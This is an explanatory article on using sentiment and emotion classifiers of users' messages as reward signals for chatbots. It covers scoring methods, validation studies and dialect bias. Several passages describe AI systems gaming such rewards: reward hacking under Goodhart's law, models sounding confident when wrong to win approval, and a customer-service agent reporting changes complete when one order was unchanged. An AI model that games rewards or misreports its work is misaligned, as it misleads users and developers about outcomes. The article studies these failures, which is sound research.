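# Sentiment and emotion classifiers as rewards for language models: what they measure and how optimising against them fails

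## What a satisfaction proxy is and why developers want one

A satisfaction proxy is a measurable substitute for user satisfaction. Chatbot developers use one because they cannot measure whether users think the replies met their needs. Examples include star ratings and the share of users who return the following week. Developers can also compute a proxy from the messages that users type anyway. A sentiment classifier (a program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative) or an emotion classifier (one that assigns text to emotions such as joy, anger or sadness) turns each message into a score, and developers take a high score as a sign that the user is satisfied. Some developers only monitor the score, but others train the chatbot to raise it, and then any difference between the score and actual satisfaction affects how the chatbot behaves.

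### What a thank-you leaves open

Suppose someone who runs a small website asks a chatbot how to delete unused accounts. The chatbot replies with a short database command, DELETE FROM users. The user writes "Perfect, thank you so much!" and closes the window. The command deletes every account on the site. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this command as an example of an answer that reads well but lacks one essential detail, the condition that limits the deletion to inactive accounts.

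In this exchange, the user's goal, the outcome of the task, and the user's satisfaction, mood and words are five separate things. The user wants the dead accounts removed from the site and all the others kept. The task has failed, or will fail as soon as the user runs the command. The user's satisfaction, meaning their own judgement that the reply met their needs, is high and will stay high until they look at the database. They may feel relieved, or still be irritated with a colleague who left the mess behind, since moods have many causes besides the last reply. They write a line of thanks, which could express the judgement, the mood or plain good manners. The classifier has access only to the text. It would correctly label the message positive, but a developer who took the label as evidence of a good answer would be wrong.

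*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which scored the sentiment of prompts that programmers at Google typed to a coding assistant, also warns that a correct answer can frustrate a user who does not understand it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) point out that satisfaction depends on whether a reply fulfilled the user's needs, goals or preferences, which a positive or negative tone does not show. They cite earlier findings that people often leave their feelings out of what they write, and that outside annotators often disagree with the people in a conversation about what those people felt.

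*UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users, treats satisfaction as a judgement that neither the model nor any outside program can observe, so the user's behaviour is only indirect evidence of it. The paper assumes only that when users correct or redirect a chatbot, they are on average trying to get a reply they will like better. This assumption can fail in a single conversation, because a follow-up message may just move the task along, or the user may have changed their mind about the goal.

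### Why developers do not simply ask

Many chatbots ask users to rate each reply with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but hardly anyone presses them. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, examined 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese AI assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. In the same sessions, they counted 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. They argue that users rarely press the buttons because doing so does almost nothing to finish their task and brings little immediate benefit.

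The few users who do rate are also unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, relies partly on thumbs ratings and cautions that the users who give them select themselves and may rate mainly the exchanges that went very well or very badly. Asking more insistently does not solve this problem. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 conversations with an Alexa assistant for cooking and household repairs, which asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end. Users gave a rating in 16.7% of conversations, far more often than they press thumbs, but the ratings still clustered around 1 and 5.

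Developers can instead pay people to judge replies, but this is expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of using such data well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Paying evaluators also raises the question of whose preferences they represent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that in one group of evaluators OpenAI reported, roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, and that the company picked evaluators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Lambert lists it as an open question whether preferences expressed as paid work carry over to the eventual users at all.

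Ferreira and colleagues put a number on part of the problem. They gave three annotators the transcripts of 100 conversations and asked them to rate each from the user's point of view. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at only 0.24 with the ratings that the users themselves had given. Ferreira and colleagues put this down to stricter standards, since the annotators' average was 2.7 against the users' 3.4. That comparison overstates the difference. The sample held twenty conversations at each of the five ratings, so the users' average within it was 3.0. Strictness alone would not explain the low correlation in any case, because a uniformly harsh judge would still put the conversations in the same order. The annotators seem to have been judging something else. (Completing the task does not stand in for the rating either: it correlated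 with users' ratings at just 0.24.)

Conversation logs, by contrast, come from the users themselves, and the developer already has them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the term implicit feedback for evidence in these logs of what a user thought of a reply, given without being asked for. It includes praise, rephrased requests, corrections, requests for missing detail, and complaints that don't say what was wrong. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, from two public collections of chatbot logs, more than half of the users' messages at later turns contained feedback. Their definition is broad enough to count a request to label a chart's axis as a sign that the first chart fell short. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a user asks whether water is wet, to be answered YES or NO, gets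 a full sentence, and points out that they had said "YES or NO only".

Developers can use sentiment to find such messages in bulk with little effort. Programmers had rated about 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns in the Google logs with a thumbs up or down, while an off-the-shelf sentiment prompt found a positive or negative tone in about 8%, nearly all of it negative. Nam and colleagues proposed using the method to select conversations for review, and as one signal among many, which is a less demanding use than training a model on it.

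Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason to use implicit feedback that does not depend on price. They took faulty replies from real conversations and had two models revise each one, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The smaller model fixed the problem in 26% of cases without the complaint and 53% with it; the larger model fixed it in 70% and 89%. For the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they had a stronger model choose the better revision. It chose the one that fixed the problem in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. If they are right, users notice faults that models miss both when writing replies and when judging them, so more automated grading would not replace users.

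This result has two limits. First, a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The complaint still helped on deliberately damaged replies, where agreement was 0.81, raising the smaller model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. Second, and more important for classifiers, the models in this experiment received the words of the complaint. A sentiment classifier would reduce the message about YES or NO to a mildly negative number that doesn't show what went wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence for reading what users write, but much weaker evidence for rewarding their tone.

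### How a score becomes part of a model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes by picking one piece after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, and at that stage it only continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this early stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

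Those later stages are forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material. In the simplest form, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a numerical score for how good a reply is. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward replies more probable and the low-reward replies less probable. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing what to write.

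No team of people could read and score every reply a language model produces in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare a limited number of replies and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and the reward model then scores the language model's replies. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. He also describes its reward signal as a proxy at best, even when it is based on careful human comparisons.

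A developer who wants to train on users' sentiment replaces paid comparisons with sentiment scores from conversation logs. Each score belongs to a message that the user writes after reading the reply, but no user is present during training. The developer can train a reward model on old logs to predict the score a new reply would have drawn, or can have another language model play the user.

The chatbot replies to a user, who has some experience of the reply and then writes another message. The classifier produces a score from that message. The score is used as a reward, directly or through a reward model, to train the chatbot, which then answers other users.

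### Where the chain can break

A satisfaction proxy can fail before the classifier has anything to work on, because the user never expresses the feeling. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at only 1.25% of user messages, since people who have what they came for often just leave. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related signal, whether users copy a reply. A copied reply probably pleased the user, but an uncopied one may have pleased them just as much. People copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treated a lack of copying or thanks as displeasure would partly learn which topics prompt those reactions.

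The classifier can also misread what the user did write. Nam and colleagues found that their sentiment prompt often marked messages that were mostly pasted error reports as negative, so they had to add a step to separate the programmer's own words from machine-generated text.

Another problem appears only once training begins, when the model learns to raise its score in ways the developer did not intend. Some of these ways are already visible in conversation logs. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, because users tended to praise a chatbot for answering improper requests that it might have refused. Those users were satisfied and their messages were positive, but a model trained on their praise would learn to refuse less.

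This problem is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The familiar wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People trust a proxy because it moved together with the real aim in the cases that somebody checked. Optimisation then searches for a high value of the proxy from any cause, including causes that hardly occurred in those cases. Helpful replies may well draw more thanks than unhelpful ones in ordinary use, but a chatbot that ends every reply with a compliment might draw thanks too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this usually develops in language models. Early in training, a higher proxy reward goes with better replies, but later the two diverge.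 The model gets better at looking good under evaluation, and seldom fails in an obvious way. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up while the quality that the developers wanted goes down.

Finally, the model can change the user. If a chatbot shifts what people want, expect or believe, they may be pleased and say so in their messages. The classifier would then label those messages accurately, but the score wouldn't reveal the change. Casper and colleagues describe a mild form of this, in which models trained on human approval can sound confident when they are wrong and get better ratings as a result. If the chatbot had admitted some doubt about its database command, it might have saved the website's accounts, but the user's reply would perhaps have been less warm.

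## How a user's message is turned into a score

The programs that score messages range from a list of words, each with an assigned number, to a large language model that reads the whole conversation and outputs a score. They differ in what text they take as input and what their scores measure, so two of them can disagree about whether the same message is a complaint.

### Word lists and keyword rules

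The simplest sentiment classifiers look words up in a list. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a free program of this kind for social media posts. Ten people each rated more than 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The program's list contains the about 7,500 terms whose average rating was not zero and on which the raters roughly agreed. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

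VADER adds up the values of the listed words in a message, after adjusting them by a few rules. In the version that Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, make available, "very" strengthens the next word by 0.293, and a "not" among the three words before a listed word multiplies its value by −0.74. A "but" halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. A last step squeezes the total, x, into the range from −1 to 1:

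score = x / √(x² + 15)

"Great" on its own scores 3.1 / √24.61, or 0.62. "Not great" has a total of −2.29 and scores −0.51. VADER's documentation, *About the Scoring*, gives 0.5 and −0.5 as typical cut-offs, and scores in between count as neutral. TextBlob, another free program, returns a polarity from −1 to 1 and a measure of how subjective the text is, according to its *Tutorial*.

A keyword rule is simpler still, because it only checks whether a message contains a listed expression. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has such a rule, which outsiders found when the company accidentally leaked the program's code. It flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that such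 a rule costs practically nothing to run, while running every message through a language model would be expensive. Keyword rules can also be used to detect pleasure. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, measured laughter by counting the string "ha" in what users typed, a rule that, if applied literally, also counts words such as "what" and "that".

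### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier can learn that people who write "it deleted my file" are usually unhappy, even though no word list has an entry for that phrase. Its developers collect thousands of posts or reviews, pay people to label them, and adjust a neural network until its output matches the labels. The network then gives a probability for each label when it receives a new message, say 0.7 for negative, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for positive. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a score of −0.6.

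Emotion classifiers work in the same way with more labels, but someone has to decide which emotions count against the chatbot. Bian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Joint Dialogue Satisfaction*, did this for 1.59 million customer messages in Chinese telephone-company dialogues. Annotators labelled the emotion in each message. A script then turned gratitude into "satisfied", no emotion into "neutral", and worry, anger, insult, disappointment and anxiety into "dissatisfied", and two graduate students checked the results. About 96% of the messages showed no emotion, and fewer than 1% showed gratitude. A model trained on these satisfaction labels learns to predict emotion, so a customer who is worried about a bill counts as dissatisfied even if the agent is handling the problem well.

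*Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations* (Felbo, Mislove and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMoji, a classifier that avoided the cost of human labels by using emojis. The network was trained to predict which emoji had been removed from a tweet, using 1.2 billion tweets that had each contained at least one of 64 common emojis. It ranked the right emoji first in 17% of cases and in its top five in 44%, compared with 1.6% and 7.8% for random guessing. Given new text, it outputs a probability for each of the 64 emojis, and these add up to 1.

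These probabilities do not yet say whether a message is good news for the chatbot. Jaques and colleagues tried DeepMoji on online chats, gave each emoji a weight by hand, and added up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄

Here p is the probability of an emoji and w is its weight. As an invented example, suppose a message gets a probability of 0.35 for an unamused face with weight −0.7, 0.25 for a crying face with weight −0.6, and 0.20 for a thumbs-up with weight 0.8, and the rest goes to emojis with weight zero. The score is −0.245 − 0.15 + 0.16, or about −0.24. Anyone who thinks a crying face usually means laughter can change its weight and get a different score from the same message.

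Other estimators learn from satisfaction ratings instead of labels for tone. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of coding agents, used standard statistical models, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Saito and colleagues trained small language networks on messages that users sent after replies from ChatGPT. The users had marked some of those replies as unsatisfying. Such marks are the most direct training target, but they are scarce. The English set held 824 messages, and only 147 followed a marked reply.

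### Language models as judges

A developer can also skip the training and prompt a large language model to produce the score. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) gives a model a transcript and has it rate the user's likely satisfaction as a single number from 1 to 5. The model is told to consider whether the replies were relevant, whether the chatbot seemed to understand, whether the user probably reached their goal, how much they had to struggle, and whether the chatbot was polite. The score therefore mixes satisfaction with task success and politeness, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

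Nam and colleagues at Google used a prompt for a narrower task, sorting a single message into one of five levels from extremely negative to extremely positive. They converted these levels into scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of messages by hand, with the surrounding conversation in view, and the program's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest for negative messages (85%) and lowest for positive ones (69%).

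### Three messages, six scorers

The message "SHORTER" comes from Saito and colleagues' data. A user asked ChatGPT for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, got a long one, typed "SHORTER", and marked the reply as unsatisfying. The table also includes two invented messages, "Great, it deleted my file again" and "ok". The VADER scores are calculated from its formula, with "ok" given the value of "okay". The other entries are illustrative examples of what each kind of scorer might plausibly return.

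| Scorer | What it reads | "Great, it deleted my file again" | "ok" | "SHORTER" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (−1 to 1) | the message | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Frustration keywords | the message | no match | no match | no match |
| Classifier trained on posts (−1 to 1) | the message | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| DeepMoji with hand-set weights (−1 to 1) | the message | −0.24 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Estimator trained on ratings (chance of dissatisfaction) | the message and the user's previous one | 60% | 20% | 50% |
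| Language model as judge (1 to 5) | the whole conversation | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the complaint about the file, the only word on VADER's list is "great", so VADER scores the message as it would a compliment. The keyword rule finds no swearing and none of its phrases. The trained classifiers' training data probably included many complaints about lost files, which lower the score to below zero even though "great" raises it. A judge that reads the conversation can also use the word "again", since the same thing went wrong earlier.

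A human reader would also struggle to tell whether "ok" means that the task is finished or that the user has given up. VADER scores it 0.23, which is neutral under the documented cut-off of 0.5, but a developer who set the cut-off at 0.05 would count every "ok" as a positive reaction.

The message "SHORTER" contains no emotional words. VADER ignores its capitals, because it gives capitals extra weight only on words in its lexicon, and only when other words in the message are in lower case. A trained classifier might treat the capitals as shouting. But the user had also typed the original request in capitals, so they probably mean nothing, and only a scorer that reads the previous message can account for that.

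### A test on a working phone system

In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues compared most of these methods on real users. Their company, Telepathy Labs, runs an automated system that books appointments and transfers callers. They took 555 of its conversations from one week, and three in-house experts marked whether the user in each was frustrated.

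They measured success with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged conversations in which the user really was frustrated, and recall is the share of frustrated users whom the program flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision (the share of flagged users who are frustrated) and recall (the share of frustrated users who are flagged) are both high, so a program can't score well by flagging everybody or only the most obvious case. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for frustrated users with the F1 for everyone else.

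| Method | What it reads | Precision | Recall | F1, frustrated | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | user's messages | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment classifier | last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment classifier | whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Emotion classifier trained on service dialogues | last message | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
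| Dialogue-breakdown detector | whole conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The company's existing keyword rule was never wrong when it flagged a user as frustrated, but it missed 99% of frustrated users. The language models did best, reaching an F1 of 0.87 against the breakdown detector's 0.71. The paper's abstract describes this as a 16% relative improvement, but the difference is 16 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms.

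Much of the gain came from the text in the language models' prompts. With only the user's last message and no examples, GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell to 0.67 and Llama's to 0.63, about level with the ordinary sentiment classifier at 0.65. Adding two examples raised both to 0.75, still well below their scores on whole conversations. The breakdown detector's result supports this. It ignores emotion and measures how much users repeat themselves, how well the messages and replies fit together, and how long the conversation runs, yet it beat every sentiment and emotion classifier.

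Callers to this system rarely said they were frustrated. Their turns averaged 3.1 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against 10.6 in a well-known research collection of service dialogues, and they showed annoyance mostly by repeating their requests. The prompt gave the language models this cue by listing repeated requests and unresolved tasks among the signs of frustration. The result also relies on observers' judgements of frustration. The three experts agreed only moderately (0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and nobody asked the callers whether they were frustrated.

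### Which text to score

A developer can score the model's own reply, the user's next message, or a prediction of that message. Suppose a chatbot deletes the wrong file and then says in a cheerful tone that the folder is now tidy. A sentiment classifier would rate the chatbot's reply positive. The user's next message, "Great, it deleted my file again", is a complaint. A program that predicts users' messages might predict thanks, because users often thank a chatbot that reports a finished job.

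A sentiment score for the chatbot's reply measures only tone, because the reply contains no evidence of how the user took it. The chatbot can also raise the score by sounding cheerful without helping the user. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found a related problem when they gave their sentiment classifier whole conversations. The system's own phrases, such as "I'm sorry", dominated the result, and the classifier flagged so many conversations that only a third of the flagged users were frustrated. A reward built on such a score would discourage apologies. Jaques and colleagues included one reward that depended only on the chatbot's text. It gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, and they acknowledged that a chatbot could easily exploit it.

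A language model can judge a reply on more than its tone. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt for rating the user's satisfaction with a reply, based on the conversation up to that point. A reply that is irrelevant, unusable or misleading gets 1, and one that is specific, complete and ready to use gets 5. The score is the model's estimate of quality, made without the user's input. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) combined a language model's grade for each reply, from 1 to 5, with a check of the user's next message for thanks or complaints about errors.

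The next message does come from the user, but it is often missing. In a third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues studied, the programmer wrote only once, so there was no reaction to score. The last reply of every conversation also has no reaction. A predictor can estimate the missing reactions, and can also score replies that no user has read, which reinforcement learning requires, but it adds its own errors to the classifier's. Jaques and colleagues note that an earlier chatbot by Shin and colleagues learned from this kind of approximation of users' sentiment and could not learn directly from real users.

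Saito and colleagues tested how well different parts of a conversation predict users' own reports of dissatisfaction. Their measure averages precision over all possible cut-offs, and random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1, given no examples, scored 20.3% from the chatbot's reply and 25.9% from the user's next message. With both, it scored only 19.9%, apparently because it classified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction. A small network trained on the users' ratings scored about the same from the reply (32.0%) as from the next message (33.1%). One method that detects unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when also given the user's previous message.

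In English, the user's words are somewhat better evidence than the reply, and a change in how the user writes may be better still. The pattern did not hold in a smaller Polish sample with only 20 dissatisfied messages. There, the reply alone gave 31% to 33% and the user's message alone gave 16% to 17%, compared with 13.2% for guessing.

### Systematic errors

Random scoring errors largely average out over many conversations, but errors that always affect the same kind of message or user remain in the average.

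Sarcasm is especially harmful because it reverses the sign of the score, so a complaint counts as praise. VADER handles sarcasm only through a short list of idioms, in which "yeah right" has the value −2. DeepMoji detected sarcasm in two sets of debate-forum posts with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.75, compared with 0.63 and 0.72 for the best earlier methods. These results are from 2017 and are weak evidence about current language models. Felbo and colleagues gave DeepMoji only the post itself, even when the data included the text it answered. Missing context remains a difficulty, because "Great, that helps" can be sincere or sarcastic depending on what came before.

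A word list can miss negation. VADER scores "I don't think this answer is great" at 0.62 because "don't" is too far from "great" for the three-word rule. More capable scorers can also give negation too much weight. In the comparison by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, even the language models produced false alarms in long negotiations over appointment times, where callers who said "no" to one slot after another were often just busy at those times.

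Very short messages are hard to score. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, excluded tweets of five tokens or fewer from their study of emotion classifiers, reasoning that so little text cannot show an emotion. The same rule would exclude the average turn on the Telepathy Labs system, as well as messages like "ok" and "SHORTER". Saito and colleagues also found short messages harder to score. The dissatisfied messages that stood out more clearly beside the user's previous message averaged 10.4 words, while those that stood out under every setting averaged 27.6.

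Norms of politeness differ between people and between languages, but most scorers treat thanks as satisfaction and its absence as neutral. In one of Saito and colleagues' examples, an English-speaking user who had asked for "10 more" ideas and then typed "5 more" reported being dissatisfied. In another, a Japanese user told the chatbot it was wrong and repeated which television programme they meant, but did not report being dissatisfied. The researchers suggest that Japanese speakers may express dissatisfaction less openly, though they also allow for differences between individuals. Their Japanese sample had only 50 dissatisfied messages.

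The best-measured error concerns dialect. Dorn and colleagues tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own regular grammar ("He ain't got no car"). The reference labels for those tweets came only from African American annotators who speak the dialect. Among tweets that expressed no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected it in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made this error less often overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on dialect tweets as on the others. It also missed joy four times as often on dialect tweets.

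Profanity explains part of the difference. The classifiers' labels, like those of annotators from outside the community, depended more on swearing and reclaimed slurs than the labels of people who speak the dialect did. Adding examples or step-by-step explanations to the prompts made almost no difference to the language models' overall accuracy. Further training of GPT-4o-mini on more diverse texts, which produced a version called Latimer, reduced the ratio for false anger only from 2.8 to 2.6. The study is limited because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, only three annotators spoke the dialect, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets had a single annotator. But the gaps are large, and they are in the same direction for all four of the strongest classifiers.

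A developer who used such a classifier to monitor a chatbot would overestimate how much anger these users expressed. If the classifier were used as a reward, it would penalise replies that did not annoy them and often fail to reward replies that pleased them.

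## How well the score reflects satisfaction, and satisfaction reflects success

A classifier can misclassify many messages and still be useful if its scores tend to rise with users' satisfaction. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores with users' own ratings of their satisfaction. Even a perfect match would not show that satisfied users got what they needed, since people can be pleased with a wrong answer.

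### Picking out dissatisfied users

In the English data of Saito and colleagues, 147 of the 824 messages (17.8%) followed a reply that the user had marked as unsatisfying. The researchers measured how well programs identified these 147 true cases using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area can be estimated by ranking the messages from most to least suspicious and averaging the precision at each true case. Precision is the share of true cases among the messages down to that point. If a list of ten messages has its two true cases in first and fifth place, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/5, and the area is 0.7. A perfect ordering gives 1, and a random ordering of a long list gives about the share of true cases, here 0.178.

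The best method in English reached about 33%. On average, when the program reached a true case, about two-thirds of the messages it had flagged so far were false alarms. This is clearly better than guessing, but a developer who acted on the flags would mostly be responding to users who had not complained.

GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, but the comparison is unfair to it because it answered only yes or no, while the small trained networks gave each message a probability. Those probabilities rank all the messages, whereas the messages GPT-5.1 marked "no" are scored as if they were in random order. A model answering this way would score about 26% if it found 60% of the true cases and 31% of its "yes" answers were correct. The seven-point gap therefore does not show that the small networks are better at recognising dissatisfaction.

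The sample is also small, with messages from only 107 conversations. Each test used about 250 messages, of which about 44 were true cases. The standard deviation of the best network's score across random divisions of the data was 2.7 points, or 6.9 points when the network read the chatbot's reply instead. Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. The labels are also imperfect, because they describe the user's opinion of the reply, which the next message may not show. Saito and colleagues found very similar messages with opposite labels.

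They also had to leave out 50 of the 157 English conversations, because the user had marked a reply as unsatisfying and then written nothing more. A program that scores the next message could not have detected those users' dissatisfaction, so the 33% applies only to dissatisfied users who kept writing.

Nam and colleagues' study of programmers at Google has a similar gap. The programmers had rated about 200 replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the sentiment prompt found a positive or negative tone in the programmer's next message in only 32 of those cases. In the rest, the next message was neutral or there wasn't one. Tone and thumb tended to agree in the 32 cases, and a link this strong would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The reported chi-square of 7.98 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Tone seems to be decent evidence when it is present, but 32 cases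 are too few to show how good.

Nam and colleagues also found that a programmer's average sentiment over four weeks correlated at 0.15 with whether that programmer used the assistant at all in the next four. They call this correlation low and point out that people stop using tools for many reasons.

Guo, Burke and Griggs (2025), in *Sentiment Matters*, found a weak correlation between automated sentiment scores and people's own ratings. Fifty people each talked to four simulated driverless vehicles on a screen, for 200 interactions in total, and afterwards rated how positive the vehicle's replies had been. GPT-4o-mini scored the tone of each reply. The lowest score in a conversation correlated at 0.199 with the person's rating, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings. For TextBlob, which uses a word list, the correlation was 0.089. The 0.199 slightly overstates the relationship,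 because it came from the best of five ways of summarising a conversation, and the median gave 0.075.

The study provides little evidence about scoring users' messages, since the programs scored only the vehicle's side of the conversation. It does show that a program can rate how positive a reply is very differently from the person who received it. The difference mattered because participants' own ratings of the tone best predicted how they judged the service. Guo and colleagues suggest that one bad moment, such as a refused request, may have affected how participants saw the whole ride.

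### Scores based on the whole conversation

Hong and Potteiger report a much stronger link in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026). They gave GPT-4.1 transcripts of support conversations at a large consumer-goods company and had it estimate each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. In the 385 conversations where they could compare them, the estimates and the customers' own ratings correlated at 0.65. Support customers often say whether their problem is solved, which probably makes their satisfaction easier to estimate than that of people chatting with ChatGPT.

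In 83 of the conversations, the model's score and the customer's rating still differed by at least two points. Hong and Potteiger calculate that the correlation would rise to 0.91 without these cases. But they acknowledge that a developer could not remove such cases from unrated conversations, because identifying them requires the customers' ratings. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the scores, so other researchers should repeat the test on other companies' customers.

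GPT-4.1 also scored the agent's handling, the outcome and the product separately, but the correlations between these scores were mostly between 0.84 and 0.94. Adding them to the overall score did not improve the prediction of customers' ratings. The separate scores seem to reflect one general impression, so a high "outcome" score is poor evidence that the outcome was good.

Other users have been harder to predict. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* used 6,474 replies that 90 Chinese users received and rated while planning meals, gifts, trips or courses of study. Language models that read the conversation up to and including the reply, but not the user's reaction, produced scores that correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with those ratings. Reusing the same user's ratings from earlier conversations did better, at 0.33, partly because some people give higher marks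 than others. A model that also had a summary of the user's history reached 0.36.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a similar failure with personalised research reports. Four language models predicted which parts real users had liked, with access to the same papers and notes as the users. The test set contained two liked items for every disliked one, and none of the models did better than always answering "liked".

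### Satisfied customers whose task failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examined whether satisfaction goes with success. Companies often test a customer-service agent by having one language model play the customer and another grade the conversation. The three Amazon researchers ran such tests on τ²-bench, a collection of retail and airline tasks. After each conversation, a program checks whether the agent made the right changes in the company's database, so the researchers knew which tasks had succeeded.

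Three people then read 150 of the conversations, seeing only the text that a customer would have seen, and rated how satisfying each was from 1 to 7. They gave 40 conversations a rating of 5 or more, and the task had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). Among all 150 conversations, 86 (57.3%) had failed, so a high rating did not separate successes from failures.

In one example, a simulated customer asked for all pending T-shirt orders to be changed to purple, size S, with a V-neck. The agent reported that the changes were complete, and the conversation ended happily. One order had not changed, but the readers gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

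Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models grade about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents (13 models, 12 of them run at two randomness settings). One grader imitated an ordinary shopper and was given only the visible text. Another, the policy-aware judge, was also given the customer's goal and the agent's database actions, and was instructed to put company rules and solving the problem ahead of politeness.

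| Who rated the conversations | What they saw | Failures among those rated satisfying | Failures among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers | visible text | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model imitating a shopper | visible text | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Policy-aware judge | visible text, goal and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| People rating mathematics tutoring | tutoring conversation | 38.7% | not given |

Approval from the policy-aware judge went with half the risk of failure. Given a random success and a random failure from Bodhwani and colleagues' data, this judge would grade the success higher about 73% of the time (counting ties as half). The imitation shopper would do so 49% of the time, no better than chance. Access to the evidence and the instruction to look for a solution seem to explain much of the difference. They did not prevent every error, since the policy-aware judge gave the T-shirt conversation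 7 out of 7.

The last row of the table comes from a separate collection of tutoring conversations. People rated 31 of them 8 out of 10 or higher, but 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. In one, the problem was to count the passes when eleven players each pass a ball three times to every other player. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and still received 10 out of 10.

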